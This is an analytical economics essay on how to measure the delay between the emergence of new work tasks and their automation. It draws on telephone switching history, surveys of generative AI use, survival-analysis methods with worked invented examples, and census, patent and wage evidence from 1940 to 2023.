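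In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri separated when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively it is used there in the long run. In their model, later arrival shifts a country's curve sideways and lighter long-run use shifts it down, so researchers can use the data to distinguish a country that started late from one that never used the technology much. Over two centuries, arrival dates in rich and poor countries have converged, while intensity of use has diverged. A technology can now reach nearly every country soon after its invention and still do little of the work in most of them.

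Automatic switching shows how far apart the two stages can be. The last two columns of the table follow from the American dates above and the dates Feigenbaum and Gross give for Britain and Australia.

| Country | First automatic exchange | Last manual exchange closed | Years from invention (1889) to first use | Years from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1892 | 1983 | 3 | 91 |
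| Britain | 1912 | 1976 | 23 | 64 |
| Australia | 1912 | 1991 | 23 | 79 |

The United States was the first of the three countries to use the machine, by twenty years, but took the longest to finish adopting it. A researcher who measured only first use would put the American delay at three years. Three countries and one invention can't establish a pattern, but they show that a short delay before first use doesn't guarantee that the rest of the adoption will be quick.

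### Generative AI: users, hours and tasks

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) think AI could be a technology on the scale of steam power or electricity, whose effects took decades, so it is probably too early to judge its full effect. They see signs that the labour market has recently been changing faster, including a 25% fall in retail sales jobs in ten years, and suspect that technology is part of the cause. As with the telephone operators, a change in headcount alone cannot show when machines took over a task.

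As with dial telephones, some figures on AI use count who uses it at all, and others measure how much work it does. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in late 2024 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. About 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9% had used it every working day, but it assisted only 1% to 5% of all working hours. The rate was lower for firms. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 5.4% were using AI to produce goods or services in February 2024. The gap exists partly because employees can use a chatbot that their firm hasn't adopted, and partly because most firms are tiny and the percentage counts them equally with large ones.

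These levels are two years old or more, and use has grown since. The gap between the measures matters more here than the levels do. In roughly the same year, the same technology had reached a quarter of workers, a twentieth of firms or a few per cent of hours, depending on the measure. Only the share of hours is close to the unit in which the adoption delay is defined, and it counts all hours in which AI helped, whether a person or the machine did the work.

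Records of what people ask AI to do come closer to showing whether it helps workers or replaces them. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers published an analysis that matched millions of conversations with the company's model Claude to tasks in O\*NET. They classified 43% of use as automation, in which the person hands over a request and takes the result with little further involvement, and 57% as augmentation, in which the person works back and forth with the model or learns from it.

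If that split held for all AI use at work, and for hours as well as conversations, AI was doing at most about 2% of American working hours on its own in late 2024 (43% of the upper figure of 5%). This upper estimate is rough. Conversations differ in length, and users of one company's model are not typical workers. More importantly, the data don't cover what happens after a conversation ends, so someone who asks for a complete draft and then rewrites every paragraph is counted as a case of automation. There is also an error in the other direction, because a sample of chat conversations omits software that calls a model automatically, which is where whole tasks are most likely to have passed from people to machines.

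The date when machines reach half of the work depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact starting share. Going from 2% to half takes about four and a half doublings. If the share doubles every year, machines reach half around the middle of 2029, and if it doubles every three years, in the late 2030s. These dates are for work as a whole, but the adoption delay applies to individual tasks, some of which will pass the halfway mark years before the average does.

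### Why quick uptake can leave tasks with people

A dial telephone could only be used in one way, and no operator connected its calls if the other end was also automatic, so as dial telephones spread, the operators' task moved to machines. A person can use a language model to draft, to check, to learn, or to do something they would otherwise have skipped, and only some of these uses move an existing task to a machine.

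With chatbots, the reorganisation also comes after adoption rather than before it. AT&T had to change its numbering, billing and telephones before the first automatic call went through in a city. Workers can start using a chatbot the day they hear of it because nothing around them has to change, which is a large part of why uptake is so fast. The changes come later, when an employer wants the task done without a person in between. Someone then has to decide where the machine gets its information, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what happens to the jobs that relied on a person noticing things along the way. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a distinction by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb between AI that fits into an existing process, such as fraud detection on card payments, and AI that brings benefits only once a firm redesigns the process around it. Firms have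 adopted the first kind quickly and the second slowly.

There are still good reasons to expect a shorter delay than AT&T's. The longest part of AT&T's delay was the wait in small towns, where the fixed cost of new equipment outweighed the savings. A small firm that rents a model over the internet pays almost no fixed cost, which largely removes that cause of delay. The firm still has to pay for rearranging the work and checking the output, and Esposito and Zhang count checking as part of the cost of automating. Both costs may fall as models improve, and a new firm that starts with machines in those roles has nothing to rearrange.

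How much the speed of automation matters to workers depends on whether they can change occupations. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, simulates two paths. When earlier automation spread gradually, workers changing occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts in labour demand and recovered about half of the lost wages. In a scenario where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, they absorb less than a third of the shifts at first and recover only about a third of the lost wages. Fan assumes the 2030 date, so it is not evidence of how fast firms are adopting AI.

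To date the transfer of a task to machines, an analyst needs the modern equivalent of Bell's count of dial telephones. For customer service, that would be the share of enquiries a company closes without a human agent, and for translation, the share of pages sent out without human editing. Companies have these figures in their logs but seldom publish them. When they do, it is worth checking whether the share covers the task's whole volume or only the part sent to the machine, and whether it counts enquiries that the machine passes on to a person as automated. Both checks come from the telephone case, where calls from a dial telephone to a manual one might have been counted as automated.

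## Calculating the lag from the two dates

For a single task, the lag is the date it was automated minus the date it emerged. Operators began connecting telephone calls in 1878, and half of Bell's telephones were automatic by 1936, so the lag was 58 years. An estimate for a whole economy has to combine the lags of many tasks, and most of those lags have no end date yet because people still do the tasks.

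There are two ways to calculate the lag. The cohort method follows the tasks of each vintage and records when machines take them over. The stock-and-flow method uses national totals, namely how much of today's labour is in new work and how fast labour's share is changing, so it needs no dates for individual tasks.

### Counting automations per year at risk

Suppose an analyst in 2026 has dated ten tasks, four to 1980, three to 2000 and three to 2020. Five were automated 4, 8, 12, 20 and 30 years after they emerged. People still do the other five, which are now 6, 6, 26, 46 and 46 years old.

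The five completed lags average 14.8 years. That average excludes the other five tasks, for which we know only that each lag will be longer than the task's present age. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025), a study of how long employees stay at a company, has the same problem with staff who have not resigned, because the records give only a minimum for their stay.

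The remedy is to count all the years in which people still did a task that machines could have taken over. People did the five automated tasks for a total of 74 years before machines took over, and they have done the other five for a total of 130, which makes 204 task-years at risk. Dividing five automations by 204 gives a hazard rate of about 2.5% a year, which is the chance that machines take over a task in the next year, given that people still do it now. If the hazard rate never changes, the average lag is one divided by that rate, or about 41 years.

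Five automations are too few for a firm estimate. By the usual calculation for rare events, they are compatible with an average lag of about 17 to 125 years. The precision depends on the number of automations and hardly on the number of tasks, so even a list of thousands of recent tasks gives an imprecise estimate if machines have taken over only a handful. With 100 automations, the uncertainty shrinks to about 20% either way.

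A survival curve, usually drawn with the Kaplan–Meier method, gives the share of tasks that people still do at each age, without assuming a constant hazard. At each age when machines take over a task, the analyst multiplies the previous share by the fraction of the tasks at risk that stayed with people.

| Age | Tasks at risk | Taken over at that age | Share still with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
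| 8 | 7 | 1 | 77% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 51% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 34% |

Only seven tasks are at risk at age 8 because the two tasks from 2020 that have not yet been automated have not reached that age. The curve falls below 50% at age 30, so the median lag is 30 years, twice the average of the completed lags. The average lag can't be calculated from the curve, because it stops at 34% and nobody knows when the remaining tasks will be automated. The median is therefore safer to report.

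The hazard and the survival curve can each be calculated from the other. *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling* (2021) shows that the share surviving to a given age is the exponential of minus the sum of the hazard over all ages up to then. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, half the tasks are automated after 35 years and the average lag is 50 years.

### Why averaging completed cases misleads

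Suppose the automation hazard has always been 2% a year for every task. An analyst in 2026 collects 1,000 tasks from each of three vintages and averages the lags of the tasks already automated. The table gives the expected results.

| Vintage | Years observed | Taken over by 2026 | Average completed lag | Task-years at risk | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 46 | 601 | 19.5 years | 30,070 | 2.0% |
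| 2000 | 26 | 405 | 11.9 years | 20,270 | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 6 | 113 | 2.9 years | 5,650 | 2.0% |

The average completed lag drops from 19.5 years to 12 and then to 3, although the true average stays at 50 years. A task from 2020 is included in the completed cases only if it was automated in under six years. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same mistake in hospital data. A sample limited to patients who have already left hospital contains too many short stays, and the distortion is worst for recent admissions. It can be negligible over a whole outbreak but still matter when researchers compare early cases with late ones, and testing whether the automation lag has shrunk requires the same kind of comparison.

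The average of completed lags also misses real changes in the hazard. If the hazard for the 2020 vintage had doubled to 4%, machines would have automated 213 of its tasks by 2026, but the average completed lag would still be 2.9 years. Over a short window, automations are spread almost evenly, so the average is close to half the window whatever the hazard.

The simplest fair way to compare vintages is to follow each one to the same age. In the invented data, machines had taken over 11% of the tasks in each vintage by age six. If the hazard doubled for the 2020 vintage, the share would be 21%. With only 100 tasks per vintage, that would mean 11 automated tasks compared with 21, and chance alone typically shifts each count by three or four.

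Another shortcut is to list the tasks that machines took over in one recent year and look up how old each one was. This works if people have created new tasks at a steady pace. If creation has been growing by 3% a year, young tasks outnumber old ones and make up more of the automations. With the same 2% hazard, the average age at takeover is 20 years instead of 50. Epidemiologists meet the equivalent problem when they trace infections backwards in a growing epidemic. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* calls it dynamical bias, one of the three main biases in measuring delays, along with censoring and right truncation (the loss of cases that have not finished yet).

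### Hazards that change with age

Dividing one by the hazard to get the average lag assumes that the hazard stays constant as a task ages. In other fields, it often doesn't. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) followed 142,776 scientists who began publishing in 2000 and found that they were much more likely to stop publishing in their early years than later. If tasks follow the same pattern, the data on a young vintage cover only the years when the hazard is highest, and the calculated average lag will be far too short.

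In the data model of Farboodi and colleagues, the hazard eventually falls. Early on, machines take over about the same number of tasks each year because they are drawing on data that existed at the start, so the hazard rises as fewer tasks remain. Later, the fraction of tasks still done by people shrinks as a power of time. At the value of η used in their simulations, the hazard is then about 0.25 divided by the number of years elapsed, or 2.5% in year 10 and 0.5% in year 50. An analyst who measured 2.5% in year 10 and assumed it would stay constant would expect half of the remaining tasks to be automated within 28 years, whereas in the model this takes 150 years.

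A practical method is to split ages into bands and estimate a hazard for each. The resignation study used breaks at six months and three years, chosen from its survival curves. For tasks, the bands might be the first five years, the next fifteen and everything after that. Recent vintages will have no data in the later bands, so an estimate for recent work has to either stop before those bands or use the later hazards from older vintages, with that substitution stated.

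People stop doing some tasks before any machine does them. The analyst should count the years up to that point and then drop the task, as the resignation study does with people who retired or lost their jobs. This is valid only if the abandoned tasks were about as likely to be automated as the rest.

The other adjustment is for tasks that enter the records late. If people began a task in 1965, the census index listed it in 1980 and machines took it over in 1990, the calculation should count only the ten years after 1980, when the task was 15 to 25 years old. It should leave out the first fifteen years because, had machines taken over the task in 1970, it might never have appeared in the index.

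### A trial with job titles

The closest thing to a large set of paired dates comes from newspaper job advertisements. Atalay and Sarada (2020), in *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work*, used 5.21 million advertisements from one Boston and two New York newspapers, printed from 1940 to 2000. They dated a job title's arrival to the year by which 1% of its advertisements had appeared and its disappearance to the year by which 99% had, after adjusting for the number of advertisements each year.

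By this measure, "comptometer operator", a job using a mechanical calculator, lasted 33 years, from 1941 to 1974, and "figure clerk" lasted 38 years, from 1950 to 1988. Neither span measures the lag between a job's emergence and its automation. Comptometers were in use from the 1880s, so the 1941 date mostly reflects where the newspaper data begin. Comptometers also already did the arithmetic, and the job title faded as electronic calculators replaced them.

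The completed-case problem arises at the end of the data. A title that first appeared in 1990 cannot have a recorded life of more than ten years, even if it is still common, because the advertisements stop in 2000. Averaging recorded lives by the year titles first appeared would produce a steep fall like the one in the invented vintages.

The choice of percentile is also a compromise. Atalay and Sarada point out that cut-offs nearer the extremes are more sensitive to a few stray advertisements, while those nearer the middle are less informative about arrival and disappearance.

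Their data are more useful for checking start dates. They matched the newspaper titles to Lin's lists of new work. Titles that entered the official lists in 2000 had appeared in the newspapers, on average, only 11 years later than titles already listed in 1965. This gap is smaller than the 35 years between the official dates partly because no newspaper date can be earlier than 1940, but some of the official dates are plainly late. "Portrait photographer" and "assistant buyer" entered the census index in 2000, yet a tenth of their advertisements had appeared before 1965. If a start date is 35 years late, a lag of 50 years is measured as 15.

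### Age, date and vintage

Even with perfect dates, a cohort study can't fully separate three influences on a task's hazard of automation: its age, the calendar year, and the year it was created. The calendar year always equals the creation year plus the age, so any two determine the third.

Suppose the hazard was 1% in 2000, 1.35% in 2010 and 1.8% in 2020 for tasks of every vintage. Machines improving by about 3% a year could alone explain this rise. Another explanation is that a task becomes 3% easier to automate with each year of age, and each year's new tasks start out 3% easier to automate than the previous year's. Both explanations fit the figures equally well. But if machines stopped improving, the hazard would level off under the first explanation and keep rising under the second.

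Autor and colleagues faced this problem with wages. Workers in titles added between 2000 and 2018 earn about 4.7% more than comparable workers in jobs that existed by 1970. The premium is 1.6% for titles added between 1980 and 2000, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. The premium may fade as work ages, or the newest work may have paid better from the start. The researchers split the titles into those linked to new technology and the rest, and found the same pattern of lower premiums for older titles in both groups. They think fading is the better explanation, since it is hard to see why both kinds of work would have become intrinsically better paid. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility because the data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

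Sudden changes in the hazard are easier to attribute than trends. If the hazard doubled in 2023 for the vintages of 1980, 2000 and 2020, something about 2023 caused it, since a smooth effect of age or vintage would not make all three jump at once. Analysts can also compare fields, and a rise confined to work that language models can do would be evidence that the models caused it. In either case the lag would be shorter for both old and new work, which is a different finding from new work being easier to automate than old work was.

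### The stock-and-flow estimate

The cohort method needs a list of tasks with dates, and no such list exists for the whole economy. The stock-and-flow method doesn't need one because it starts from Acemoglu and Restrepo's steady-path formula, in which the lag is n divided by the creation rate.

If labour is spread evenly over the tasks that people do, the tasks created in the past year employ a fraction of all labour equal to the creation rate divided by n. The lag is one divided by that fraction, so on a steady path the lag is

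lag = 1 / (yearly share of labour in new work)

and the analyst doesn't need to know n. Esposito and Zhang, using the job-title data of Autor and his co-authors, put 9.9% of American labour in 2018 in titles added since 2000. Over 18 years that is 0.55% a year, and one divided by 0.0055 is about 180 years. The order of automation makes little difference to this calculation. If machines took over tasks at random and not from the oldest upwards, the same 9.9% would give about 173 years.

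The choice of data matters a great deal more.

| Labour in new work | Share | Period | Implied steady-path lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles added 2000–2018, by title counts | 9.9% | 18 years | 182 years |
| Titles added 1990–2018, by title counts | 20.1% | 28 years | 139 years |
| Titles added 1970–2018, by title counts | 32.8% | 48 years | 146 years |
| Titles added 1970–2018, by matched answers | 18.3% | 48 years | 262 years |
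| Titles added in the 1980s, measured in 1990 | 3.8% | 10 years | 263 years |
| Titles added in the 1990s, measured in 2000 | 11.4% | 10 years | 88 years |

The last two rows differ by a factor of three, probably because the 1990 edition of the index is sparse. An estimate from a single decade is therefore nearly useless. Adding the decades' shares together doesn't solve the problem, because each is a fraction of a different year's labour. The shares for the 1990s and for 2000–2018 add up to 21.3%, but Esposito and Zhang find 20.1% when they measure both against labour in 2018.

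A constant delay before titles enter the index does not bias this estimate. If every title enters ten years late, the titles added since 2000 describe work that emerged from 1990 to 2008, and on a steady path that work employs the same share of labour as work that emerged since 2000. The cohort method, however, would underestimate the lag by ten years.

Delays in recording new work matter when the economy is changing. Esposito and Zhang simulated a gradual AI improvement in which hours of paid work dip by 0.23% and recover after about seven years. When new work took one to three years on average to reach the statistics, the measured dip was 0.6% to 1.0%, and the measured recovery took 8 to 12 years.

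### When labour's share is falling

Labour's share of income in the American economy has fallen by about 6 percentage points in two decades, or 0.003 a year, so the economy has not been on a steady path. If we treat labour's share of income as equal to its share of tasks, we can suppose that n is 0.6 and falling at that pace.

The creation rate is the yearly share of labour in new work multiplied by n, or 0.0055 × 0.6 = 0.0033. Since n falls by 0.0030 a year, the difference between the automation and creation rates, the automation rate must be 0.0033 + 0.0030 = 0.0063. At that rate, automating all the tasks that people do today would take 0.6 / 0.0063, or about 95 years. Repeating the calculation with n = 0.54, its value after the fall, gives about 90 years.

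The 95-year lag applies to a task that people begin today, if the automation rate stays where it is. The tasks that machines are taking over now would be about 180 years old if creation had always run at 0.0033 a year. The same invented economy therefore has a lag of 95 years looking forward and 180 looking back, so a stock-and-flow figure needs to be labeled as one or the other.

### Why the figure is too long

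A lag of 180 years implies that machines in 2018 were taking over work people first did in the 1830s. Telephone switching took 58 years, which was slow by most standards. One case can't establish the average lag, but there are good reasons to think the calculation misses most of the movement.

Labour's share gives only the difference between the creation rate and the automation rate, and many pairs of rates have the same difference. If the index misses a new task that machines later take over, both rates come out too low by the same amount, and n is unaffected. The table holds n at 0.6 and its decline at 0.003 a year, and varies only the creation rate.

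| Creation rate | Implied automation rate | Years for machines to cross today's human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0033 | 0.0063 | 95 |
| 0.0066 | 0.0096 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 26 |

Missed creation on this scale is plausible, because the index records neither short-lived work nor new duties under old titles.

The outflow is also hard to measure directly. Esposito and Zhang calculated the ratio of labour in titles added between 1990 and 2018 to losses in occupations that shrank. It was 1.09 when they measured losses relative to overall job growth and 2.92 when they counted only absolute losses. They present this as an accounting exercise because occupations shrink for many reasons besides automation. An occupation that grows while half its tasks are automated adds nothing to the losses.

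Uneven employment across tasks also lengthens the estimated lag, because new tasks usually employ few people at first. If each new task employs half as many people as an older one, the true creation rate is double the rate inferred from labour, and the steady-path lag falls from 182 years to 91.

Finally, machines don't take over tasks strictly in order of age, so the stock-and-flow figure is an average that includes tasks people keep doing until the work goes out of use. The tasks that machines take over can have much shorter lags.

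The error can also go the other way. *Long Tails, Automation and Labor* (2023) ranks the tasks in a model economy by how much output they account for. Machines do the top-ranked tasks, while new tasks start as niches at the bottom and climb as others become obsolete. If automation extends the machines' range by σ a year and the ranking turns over at a rate of δ a year, the fraction of tasks done by machines settles at σ/δ.

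With invented values of σ = 0.008 and δ = 0.02, machines do 40% of tasks and people do the rest. A new task that survives is automated after about 46 years. But if every task is equally likely to become obsolete, 60% of new tasks disappear before then, and people keep a new task for an average of 30 years. The stock-and-flow formula gives this average, which is about 16 years too short for the tasks that machines eventually do.

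The missed flows are probably the larger error, because counting them can cut the estimate by half or more even if labour's share does not change. The figures of 95 and 180 years are better treated as rough ceilings than as central estimates.

### Checking a claimed lag

These questions apply to any published or proposed figure.

- What is the unit? A lag for tasks differs from one for job titles, occupations or technologies.
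- Which two events does it run between? The start may be the first paid work or the first entry in an official list. The end may be the first capable machine or the takeover. If the dates are ranges, the lag is a range too. Work that arrived between 1980 and 2000 and passed to machines between 2012 and 2018 has a lag of 12 to 38 years.
- What threshold marks the end, and is it the same for every period compared? For telephone calls, half of Bell's telephones gives 58 years and the last Bell exchange gives 100.
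- What happened to the unfinished tasks? If the estimate leaves them out, recent lags will look short. An average near half the time since the work appeared is a warning sign. The share of each vintage automated by the same age is a better comparison.
- Does it weight by jobs or by titles? Suppose machines take over one task with 100,000 workers after 10 years and nine tasks with 1,000 workers each after 50 years. The average lag is 46 years by title and 13 years by job. The average by job is closer to what workers experience, and the average by title is closer to how quickly machines spread across kinds of work.

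## Has the lag shrunk? Census and patent evidence from 1940 to 2023

Nobody has measured the lag for successive generations of work, so the evidence on a trend is indirect. Economists have measured how strongly inventions cut employment, how fast people lose tasks to machines, how pay in new jobs compares with pay in older ones, and how long a technology keeps creating jobs. Together, these results suggest that machines have taken over work somewhat faster since the 1980s, which would shorten the lag. But most of these results would also fit an unchanged lag and slower creation of new work.

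### Inventions that replace work and inventions that add to it

In a 2024 study, Autor and colleagues compared the text of every US patent issued from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automating if it resembled the duties described in the Labor Department's catalogue, and as augmenting if it resembled the job titles in the census index, which mostly name what an occupation produces or provides. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail-processing equipment matched the duties of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the job titles in the group of occupations that includes fingernail technicians.

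In each decade the researchers kept the closest 15% of matches and counted the patents linked to each occupation, giving more weight to frequently cited patents. The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another. For example, a patent for storing confidential information augments computer scientists and automates the work of billing clerks. Occupations with many automating patents also tend to have many augmenting ones, with a correlation of 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018. The researchers therefore separate the two effects using occupations where one kind of patent clearly outweighed the other, such as elevator operators, telegraph operators and typesetters before 1980.

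Inventors may also focus on an occupation because it is growing, in which case hiring would have caused the patents. Autor and colleagues therefore use only the patents they could predict from breakthroughs two decades earlier. If a discovery in the 1960s led to a burst of patents in the 1980s, hiring in the 1980s can't have caused the discovery. On this test, augmenting inventions still produced new job titles and more employment, while automating inventions reduced employment and produced no new titles. The test is less convincing where a slow trend, such as rising demand for health care, attracted inventors in the 1960s and was still raising employment twenty years later.

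The researchers compared 1940–1980 with 1980–2018. Automating inventions were associated with larger job losses in the later period, but augmenting inventions were not associated with larger job gains. In Microeconomic Insights, they tentatively suggest that automation may be outpacing augmentation.

Their results for new titles point the same way. Among occupations in the same broad group, having 10% more augmenting patents was associated with about 2.6% more new titles per decade before 1980 and about 1.4% more after. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Augmenting inventions seem to bring less new work than they used to.

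None of this evidence measures the lag, for three reasons. First, patent counts are a poor way to compare decades. The researchers keep the closest 15% of matches in every decade, so a count shows how an occupation ranked at the time, not how much technology arrived. For this reason, Autor and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about acceleration in their 2022 draft.

The forty-year windows also hide the timing of job losses. An occupation that lost half its jobs five years after a run of patents looks the same as one that lost them after thirty-five years.

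The third reason is that the descriptions of workers' duties for 1980–2018 come from the catalogue's 1977 edition, so a patent can count as automating only if it resembles a task that people already did in 1977. If people began a task in 1990 and machines took it over in 2005, the data record neither event. The larger job losses since 1980 are therefore evidence about older work, and they could have happened even if machines took just as long as before to take over work created after 1977.

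The census titles give a rough picture of one generation of new work. Between 1940 and 1980, many new titles appeared in middle-paid production and clerical occupations, and bookkeepers, foremen and mechanics were among the fastest-growing groups. After 1980, far fewer new titles appeared in production and clerical work, and employment there declined. If, between 1980 and 2010, machines took over many of the tasks created around 1960, those tasks lasted twenty to fifty years. This range is a guess, because nobody knows whether the jobs that disappeared consisted of tasks from around 1960 or much older ones.

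### Tasks lost and gained each year

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) comes closer to measuring a rate of automation. It examines labour's share of income in about sixty American industries and isolates the part of each rise or fall that changes in wages and the cost of capital can't explain. It attributes unexplained falls to displacement, meaning that machines had taken over tasks, and unexplained rises to reinstatement, meaning that people had gained new tasks.

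From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. Labour's share changed little in manufacturing, services, construction or agriculture over that period, according to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Growth in total wages per person slowed from 2.5% a year to 1.33%.

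If firms spend the same amount on every task, a 0.48% annual fall in the demand for labour means that machines took over 0.48% of the tasks people were doing each year. At that pace, machines would need 1 / 0.0048, or about 208 years, to take over all of them. The same calculation for reinstatement gives the time people would need to create as many new tasks as they now perform.

| Period | Displacement per year | Reinstatement per year | Years for machines to take over today's human tasks | Years to create as many tasks as people now do |
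|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% | 0.47% | 208 | 213 |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% | 0.35% | 143 | 286 |

The fourth column comes closest to measuring a trend in the lag, and its values fall by almost a third. They are times calculated from a rate, assuming that machines take over the oldest tasks first and that the rate never changes.

The last column rises by a third over the same years. Both columns would give the lag on a steady path, and they nearly agree for 1947–1987. After 1987 they differ by a factor of two, so an analyst who used only the creation of new work to estimate the lag would conclude that the lag had grown.

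The job-title data since 2000 give an estimate of 95 years for machines to take over today's human tasks, compared with 143 in the table. The estimate is shorter because title counts suggest that new work is created faster, at 0.55% of labour a year, and because labour's share fell faster after 2000 than over 1987–2017 as a whole.

### What the net figures hide

Like the estimates from job titles, these times are too long, because the method records only the balance of gains and losses. It assumes that in any five-year period an industry either loses tasks to machines or gains new ones, but not both.

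Suppose machines take over 1.5% of an industry's human tasks every year while people gain new tasks equal to 1.2%. The method records only the net change, as displacement of 0.3% and no reinstatement. At the actual rate, machines would need 67 years to take over the industry's human tasks, but the recorded rate implies 333 years.

The method misses an unknown amount of turnover within industries, where machines take over some tasks and new work replaces them. The table adds the same invented amount of this hidden turnover to both periods.

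| Hidden turnover per year | Years for machines to take over human tasks, 1947–1987 rates | The same, 1987–2017 rates | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 143 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 102 | 83 | 18% |
| 1% | 68 | 59 | 13% |
| 2% | 40 | 37 | 8% |

Hidden turnover makes the lag much shorter and the change in the lag smaller. If 2% of tasks turn over unseen each year, the lag falls by three years, too little for any available data to detect. If the rate of hidden turnover changed after 1987, the true lag could have shrunk a good deal or lengthened.

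Part of the recorded rise in displacement may also come from slower creation of new tasks. In the invented industry, if people gain new tasks at 0.9% a year instead of 1.2% and the rate of automation stays the same, recorded displacement doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. The opposite error occurs in industries with a net gain, where faster automation looks like slower reinstatement.

### Pay in newer and older job titles

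Another approach is to measure how quickly new work loses its pay premium. The table gives the premium that Autor and colleagues found for each vintage, compared with similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county whose job titles existed by 1970. The units are log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

| Titles added | All new titles | Linked to new technology | Other new titles |
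|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | about 0 | −1.3 |

The table compares titles of different ages and does not follow the same titles over time. The survey covers 2011 to 2023, so the titles in the three rows were on average about 8, 27 and 42 years old. A line through the figures for all new titles crosses zero at about 37 years. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo find that a technology's presence in the job market peaks after 35 years, and the two numbers together look like an estimate of the lag.

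The wage premium for new work can disappear without automation, which is the main reason its disappearance isn't reliable evidence of automation. When a job title is new, few people have the skill, and employers pay extra for it. As more people learn the skill, the premium disappears, even if employers want just as much of the work done. Autor and colleagues favour this explanation, though they say their data can't separate it from falling demand, the only one of the two that could be a sign of automation.

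Some of their older evidence supports the skills explanation. They traced individual workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Those in new job titles in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than comparable workers, after controlling for whether they were still in new work. Part of the premium seems to have stayed with the worker, so it probably reflected the worker's knowledge more than the task.

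The surviving titles are also a selected group, because the survey misses any title that had lost all its workers before 2011. Suppose a vintage begins with ten titles of equal size, five that pay a 10% premium and five that pay none, so the average premium is 5%. If firms automate three of the well-paid titles, the average among the survivors drops to 2.9%, although nobody's pay has changed. If firms automate three of the others, it rises to 7.1%. Firms have more to gain from replacing expensive workers, which suggests that some of the apparent fading is due to selection. But machines have often taken over routine work that paid no premium, and in that case the true fading would be steeper than the table shows.

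Older titles may have paid little extra even when they were new. In 1950, workers in titles added since 1930 earned a premium of 1.4 log points, after the same adjustments. Workers in titles of roughly that age now earn a premium of 4.7 log points. If the titles of the 1970s started out nearer to 1.4, their premium can't have fallen much, and the slope in the table mostly reflects better-paid new work in recent decades. The comparison is rough because the 1950 earnings records contain known errors and pay differences were smaller then.

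Even if the premium does fade with age, one survey can't show whether it now fades faster. To test that, researchers would need to match workers to titles in a similar way, using data from around 1990, and check whether titles that first appeared in the 1970s had already lost their premium within 20 years.

In the 2024 study, a new title's use in English-language books typically fell by 20% to 50% in the three to five decades after it entered the census index. At that pace, use would halve in 30 to 155 years. Writers also stop using a title when it goes out of fashion or gets a new name, so the decline isn't a measure of automation.

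### How long people work with a new technology

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, propose that graduates' pay rose so much faster than other workers' after 1980 because graduates learn new technologies sooner and other workers catch up later. To test this, they needed to know when each technology emerged and who worked with it afterwards.

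An earlier version, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers looked for two-word phrases, such as "fiber optic", that were common in patents but absent from ordinary English before 1930. They kept those that led to a technology's page on Wikipedia. They dated a technology's emergence to the first year in which at least 100 patents mentioned its phrase, provided that the number doubled in the following five years. They then searched for the phrases in job advertisements from 2010 to 2023.

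These start dates are noisy. The draft's list of each year's leading new technology has "suction cup" in 1932, a class of USB storage devices in 1950, and a type of memory chip from the 1990s in 1968. In the last two cases, the phrase was presumably older and more general than the Wikipedia page it led to. Errors like these matter less for averages over thousands of technologies, but they rule out using the list to date a particular kind of work.

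According to the final figures in the NBER digest, 57% of the jobs associated with a technology require a degree when it emerges and 34% do 80 years later, a slow decline of about 0.3 percentage points a year. The researchers gave each advertisement the average share of graduates in its occupation, whatever the advertisement itself asked for, so one for a judge counts as 98% and one for a paralegal as 45%. The decline therefore reflects changes in which occupations use the technology.

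Hassan and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish a technology that has become easier to use from one that more people have learned to use. In both cases people still do the work, so the falling share of graduates, like the wage premium, is evidence about who does it.

The number of jobs bears more directly on the lag. A technology's share of job advertisements grows about ninefold in its first 35 years and then declines slowly. In the researchers' model, the decline comes from newer technologies taking over the market, though automation could also explain it. The growth is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with machines quickly taking over all the work that a technology creates. Individual tasks could still come and go much faster. For example, punching cards for early computers vanished as a task while employment in computing kept growing.

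The peak at 35 years also comes from comparing technologies of different ages in the same few years. Technologies that were 35 years old between 2010 and 2023 emerged between 1975 and 1988, when computing and biotechnology were spreading, so the peak might reflect that generation rather than that age. The researchers partly checked this by estimating the pattern separately for 2010–2015 and 2016–2023, and they report stable results. If the peak had come from one generation, the peak age would have risen by about seven years between the two periods.

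That check is the only test of a trend in these data, and it showed no sign that technologies were passing through their life cycle faster in the later years. It compares two adjacent periods, both mostly before generative AI. The researchers have no evidence for longer periods because they observe jobs only from 2010 on. Their model assumes that every generation of technologies ages at the same speed, so the 35-year figure can't show whether the lag has shrunk.

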